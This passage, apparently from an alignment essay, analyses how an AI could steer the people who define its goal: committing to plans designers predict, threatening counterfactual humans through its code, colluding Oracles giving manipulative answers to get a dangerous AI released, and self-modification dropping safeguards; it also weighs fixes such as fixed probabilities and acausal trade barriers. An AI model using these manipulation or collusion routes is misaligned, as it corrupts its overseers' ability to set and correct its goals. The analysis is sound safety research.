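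A laboratory could also keep the people who will write the note away from the model during its training. The model could then influence them only through test reports and conversations with colleagues. This is practical for a small group of writers, but not for a worldwide consultation about a model that thousands of people have helped to test.

### When the designers predict what the AI will do

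An AI that has never run can still affect people who predict it. The standard illustration is *Newcomb's problem*. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has studied you and set out two boxes. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. The predictor has left, and you must choose whether to take only the closed box or both.

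People who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000. Yet the million is either already in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes gains you $1,000 either way. Your choice is evidence about the prediction because both come from the way you think. A choice that changes the probability of something in this way, without causing it, has *evidential influence* on it.

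Designers who analyze an AI before its launch are in the predictor's position. Suppose they conclude from the code that the AI will carry out plan B whatever happens. They spend the months before the launch preparing for plan B, and many of them come to think that v is a sensible goal. Then noise blocks the signal, and they write their note. They write v with probability 0.6, whereas without this expectation they would have written u with probability 0.7 and v with probability 0.3.

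Plan A still produces 10 units of u, and plan B 12 units of v. Under the rule for scoring policies by what people would write given ¬X, the two come out as follows:

Plan A, without the commitment: 0.7 × 10 = 7

Plan B, with a predicted commitment: 0.6 × 12 = 7.2

Plan B, with the probabilities held fixed: 0.3 × 12 = 3.6

An AI that counts its evidential influence commits to plan B. That choice wastes almost half of what the AI could have achieved by the standards of people it has not influenced.

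Plan B scores higher than plan A as long as the designers predict correctly more than two thirds of the time. If they are right 90 percent of the time, for example, plan B scores 12 × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 6.84, and plan A scores 10 × (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 6.7.

The AI is less tempted to commit to plan B when it has a better honest option. The compromise plan, which produces 8 units of each goal, scores 8, so committing to plan B is better only if it raises the probability of v above two thirds. If the AI can investigate the answer before acting, its expected score is 10.6, and the commitment must raise the probability of v above 88 percent to beat that.

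### What different decision theories do with the prediction

*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an option by the outcomes to expect given that the agent chooses it. Choosing plan B is evidence that the designers foresaw plan B, so an evidential AI uses 0.6. In Newcomb's problem, the same AI takes only the closed box.

*Functional decision theory* treats a decision as the output of a procedure and evaluates it by what follows wherever anyone runs or models that procedure. An AI that follows this theory also uses 0.6 if the designers predicted its choice by working through its code. If they expected plan B only because older models had chosen it, their prediction doesn't depend on this AI's procedure, so the AI treats it as fixed. An evidential AI might still treat its own choice as evidence of what they expected.

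*Causal decision theory* evaluates a choice only by its effects. A choice on launch day can't change an earlier prediction, so an AI that follows this theory gives v the same probability under every plan it considers. It takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

An AI that reasons causally has no motive to steer its designers, but the probability it treats as fixed need not be 0.3, because it has to guess what they predicted. If it is sure that they expected plan A, it gives v a probability of 0.3 and follows plan A. If it is sure that they expected plan B, it gives v a probability of 0.6 and follows plan B, which then scores 7.2 against 4 for plan A. Either prediction is self-fulfilling if the AI is sure of it. When the AI is unsure, it follows plan B if it thinks the chance that its designers expected plan B is more than about 52 percent.

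The formal results on uninfluenceable learning don't settle this. In the model that Armstrong and colleagues use, the environment responds to the AI's actions, not to predictions of what it would do, so the model doesn't cover designers who read the AI's code and change their minds.

### Studying the code left behind

After a failed launch, people will want to examine the finished AI to learn why it didn't start and decide whether to try again. They might run parts of it, or read enough of its code to predict what it would have done in the world where the signal arrived. If their note depends on what they find, the actual AI's policy affects the note through the code that both worlds contain.

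Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on decision theory, raised this problem for Christiano's definition of a goal in the discussion under *formalizing value extrapolation*. Christiano's emulated person outputs a number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible. Dai worried that the AI could use "acausal control" to make this person output a definition that is easy to maximize. If the person thinks about the AI before deciding, the decision depends partly on the AI's policy. On further thought, Dai considered this a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever the hypothetical person is supposed to output.

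Another commenter replied that the AI cannot control a process that takes no input from it. The process therefore has to keep the AI out, which is the reverse of the usual problem of boxing an AI. It should take no input at all, and it should avoid running the AI internally, just as it should avoid running any other dangerous AI. The commenter added that the AI is supposed to control how much value the world has under the definition, but not the researchers who write the definition.

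The reply works if people ignore the AI. But they may choose not to, as another commenter pointed out. Once the simulated people understood enough theory to do so safely, they might partly simulate the AI to see how it would behave under different definitions of its goal. Christiano's approach allowed this. When deciding how to reward the AI, his emulated people could run it and watch it reason about them, which would give them detailed control over its behavior.

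One commenter saw this as a trade. The AI has power over our world but cares only about the number, while the people in the hypothetical environment control the number and care about our world. The AI could therefore make our world a utopia in return for a high number.

The people in a blocked world also care about the actual world, where people almost identical to them live with the AI, so they could be swayed by threats as well as offers. For example, the AI's code might show that it would carry out u in the cruelest way the wording allows, but carry out v kindly. The people in the blocked world might then write v to protect their counterparts. The AI would never have to send them a message, because they would learn of the threat by reading its code.

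The damage from this depends on how closely people study the code. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they analyze it well enough to detect a commitment to plan B, and that detecting it raises the probability of v from 0.3 to 0.6. The overall probability of v then rises only to 0.33. Plan B scores 3.96, far below plan A's 7, so the commitment isn't worth making.

A small leak can still change a close decision. If plan B produced 23 units of v, it would score 6.9 with no influence and 7.59 with the leak, so the AI would mistakenly choose it over plan A. But by the standards of uninfluenced people, plan B would be only 0.1 worse.

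In general, suppose there are two possible goals, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AI's policy can shift the probability of v by at most d. The leak then changes any plan's score by at most d. It can raise the chosen plan's score by up to d and lower the best plan's score by up to d, so the AI's choice is at most 2d worse than the best plan. With a leak of 3 percentage points, the AI's choice is at most 0.06 worse. Precautions that keep the counterfactual humans from paying much attention to the AI are therefore worthwhile even if they are imperfect.

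### Whether these counterfactuals amount to causal decision theory

Soares's question about an agent playing against its own copy was part of a broader objection, made in the discussion under Armstrong's 2015 post, that Armstrong's device basically implements causal decision theory. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is always right when X happens but may be wrong under ¬X, an agent that chooses by supposing ¬X takes both boxes. Since X almost always happens, the agent almost always finds the closed box empty. Christiano agreed that making decisions with these counterfactuals gives causal decision theory, and had used the idea himself to construct a causal agent.

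Armstrong meant the method only for outside events, and his example was a button that lets people correct an AI. If designers define the AI's goal by what happens when nobody presses the button, the AI may be able to manipulate whether anyone presses it. He therefore makes the correction depend on both the button and the chance event X, and defines the counterfactual by ¬X alone.

The blocked signal is such an event. It determines whose note counts, and an AI with any decision theory could use that note. But designers must still decide whether P(answer is v | ¬X) may change with the policy the AI is considering. If they forbid that change, the AI must treat this one quantity much as a causal agent would.

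Soares's objection then applies in part, but the loss he described is that of somebody who ignores the prediction in Newcomb's problem and so loses a million dollars. An AI that ignores its designers' predictions loses only the chance to serve an easier goal, a chance the designers never wanted it to have.

### A barrier to acausal trade

An AI might also gain from bargains with other AI systems it never meets. *Acausal Trade* describes how two agents can both benefit if each predicts what the other wants and does it, even if they can't communicate and have no direct evidence that the other exists. An AI that had taken over the counterfactual world might write the note with such a bargain in mind.

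Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers* proposes a way to prevent such deals, using an example with two AI systems that cannot affect each other. Clippy values only paperclips and Stapley only staples. Each can cooperate by making 10 of what the other values, or defect by making one of what it values itself. They know they are identical apart from their locations and goals, so each expects the other to choose as it does. Each therefore expects to get 10 of what it values if it cooperates and only one if it defects, so both cooperate.

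Let X be the event that turns Clippy on, which is almost certain, and let p be the number of paperclips. Armstrong replaces Clippy's utility p with

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X).

The second term is the expected number of paperclips if Clippy never turns on. Stapley gets the same change, using the event that turns Stapley on. If both are cooperators and Clippy never turns on, Stapley can't know this and still makes the 10 paperclips. If both are defectors and Clippy never turns on, nobody makes any paperclips.

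| What both do | p | E(p given ¬X) | p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | about 10 | about 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Cooperation is now worth about 0 and defection is still worth 1, so Clippy and Stapley both defect. The subtracted term varies with Clippy's policy because Stapley reasons the same way as Clippy, even though the term looks like a constant. The barrier works by letting the policy affect this term and then subtracting it.

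One reader objected that anyone who gets to choose the payoffs can obviously make two agents defect. The reply was that the formula removes whatever an agent gains from acausal trade and keeps what it gains from its own direct actions, rather than removing the 10 by hand. Another reader worried that an agent could raise its score under such a formula by replacing everyone who makes paperclips with its own subagents, so that their output counted as its own. Armstrong's formula gives Clippy no reason to do this, because it still subtracts the paperclips the others would have made if Clippy had never been turned on. Taking over their work raises the score only if it leads to more paperclips overall.

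Readers also asked whether such an agent would care too much about staying alive. Armstrong's event concerns only whether the AI turns on. If Clippy turns on and somebody later destroys it, the paperclips that result from its earlier work still count in full.

### Partners who can see whether the AI is on

The barrier fails if Stapley can check whether Clippy exists. Stapley can then withhold the paperclips when Clippy is off, so E(p | ¬X) falls to 0 and cooperation is worth 10 again. Even an unreliable check can be enough. If Stapley notices Clippy's absence with probability c, then E(p | ¬X) is 10 × (1 − c) and cooperation is worth 10c, which beats defection when c exceeds 10 percent.

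In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong (2019) separates cases where the agents interact after deciding from cases where they never do. His barrier prevents an agent from cooperating with a copy in another universe, but not with a copy in the next room. The AI's designers are more like a partner in the next room, because they can see whether the AI started and, if it did, they will interact with it afterwards and can reward or punish it.

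A simulation causes the same difficulty. If the AI is in a simulation, X happens there too, and whoever runs the simulation can see whether the AI turned on. They can choose to reward the AI only if it runs and does what they want, and the barrier does not affect that reward. An AI that is unsure whether it is in a simulation may therefore act partly to benefit possible simulators. Armstrong's realism factor, which gives such worlds less weight, reduces this effect.

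The barrier also doesn't prevent influence on the note. In the example with plans A and B, the 12 units of v exist only if the AI runs and carries out plan B. Nobody produces them in the blocked world, so the subtracted term is 0 and the commitment still scores 7.2. The barrier removes gains that would arrive whether or not the AI came on, but this gain arises because the AI's expected behavior changes the standard people set for it.

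### Moving the event or hiding the code

Moving the chance event to before training removes the influence of what the AI does while people train and test it. It also removes any predictions people would have made by studying the trained model, but not predictions based on the training plan or on experience with older models. Designers could move the event to before anyone had planned the AI, but then nobody would know what the note was for.

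If no other copy existed, Armstrong's 2012 device for erasing the source code at random would prevent people from studying the code after a failed launch and keep the team from sending the signal again. But a 1 percent chance of destroying a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost the laboratory $10 million on average. Losing the model would also shock the people writing the note much more than a faulty wire would.

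A time lock that kept everyone out of the code until the note was finished would be cheaper and less alarming, but the staff would still remember how the AI worked and what it had done in tests. The lock therefore helps most if the designers have trouble predicting the AI without access to it, and does little about predictions they made before the launch.

### Holding the answer's probabilities fixed

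The remaining fix lets people predict the AI but prevents it from benefiting from their predictions. The AI first calculates the probabilities of what people would write given ¬X if everyone who tried to predict its behavior had expected some default policy. It then holds those probabilities fixed while it compares its real options. In the example, they stay at 0.7 and 0.3, so plan B scores 3.6 whatever the designers foresee. Armstrong's paper on motivated value selection has a similar aim and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent with no motive to manipulate how people choose its values.

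This rule requires more than causal reasoning. A causal AI that believes its designers expected plan B assigns v a probability of 0.6 and follows plan B. Under this rule, the AI ignores that expectation and assigns v a probability of 0.3.

Causal reasoning also helps against partners that make commitments. Suppose two counterfactual Oracles each earn reward only when nobody sees their answer, and each has a manipulative answer that would lead people to release a dangerous AI. If people read the second Oracle's manipulative answer while the first's is erased, the released AI makes sure the first Oracle gets full reward, provided the first Oracle also gave its manipulative answer, and vice versa. Two causal Oracles would not start this exchange, because neither can cause the other to take part.

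But even a causal Oracle has a reason to join if the second Oracle visibly commits itself first. When an erasure hides the first Oracle's answer, people will probably read the second's, and then the first earns full reward only if its answer was manipulative. If the first Oracle instead treats the second as expecting a harmless default from it, the second has nothing to gain by committing, and the exchange doesn't begin. A clever second Oracle could still pretend that it would have given the manipulative answer no matter what anyone did, and the first would then have to recognize the pretense.

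The rule also brings back part of a difficulty that the blocked signal avoided. The start signal can fail without any change to the AI's program, but the AI must now imagine that its designers expected behavior the program would not produce. This is possible, because people can misjudge a program, but the AI would have to explain how competent designers analyzed the code and got it badly wrong. Its explanation could affect what it thinks they would write.

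Designers could instead record their own estimate of the probabilities before building the AI. The AI could update those probabilities on evidence about people's values, but not on anything that depended on its own policy. The two are hard to separate in practice. If a diary entry from the month before the launch praises v, the writer may always have valued v, or may have got used to the idea of plan B.

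These difficulties affect how accurate the probabilities are, but the AI still gains nothing from changing people's expectations, so holding the probabilities fixed is the best of the repairs. It works better if the chance event also comes early, because the rule then has to exclude less of people's experience with the AI.

### Whether the AI would keep the rule

An AI that can modify itself might discard the rule, depending on how its designers implemented it. If the fixed probabilities are part of its goal, it has a reason to keep them. It values plan A at 7 and plan B at 3.6. A modified version that let its policy change the probabilities would choose plan B, which is 3.4 worse by the AI's present goal.

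If the designers instead give the AI a general habit of ignoring predictions, it has a reason to drop the habit. Suppose a partner will read the AI's code tomorrow and provide 10 units of u in advance if it expects the AI to do a job in return. Doing the job would lose the AI 1 unit. An AI that ignores predictions would take the 10 units and skip the job, so the partner would offer it nothing. If the AI rewrites itself today to keep such agreements, it causes the partner to predict tomorrow that it will do the job, and it gains 9 units overall. The rewrite is a good choice even under causal decision theory.

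A commenter under *Acausal trade barriers* said that causal decision theory is not stable and that nobody is sure what an agent using it would turn into. Another replied that Armstrong's barrier could be combined with a stable decision theory. Fixed probabilities written into the goal can also be combined with one, since they can determine the value of outcomes for an AI that uses evidential, functional or causal decision theory.

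A causal AI that rewrites itself has no reason to respond to predictions its designers made before the change, because it can no longer affect them. But if one general habit protects both the note and its other dealings, the AI may unintentionally remove the note's protection. The designers therefore need to put the fixed probabilities into the goal itself, and check that training has done so, before they let the AI modify its own code.
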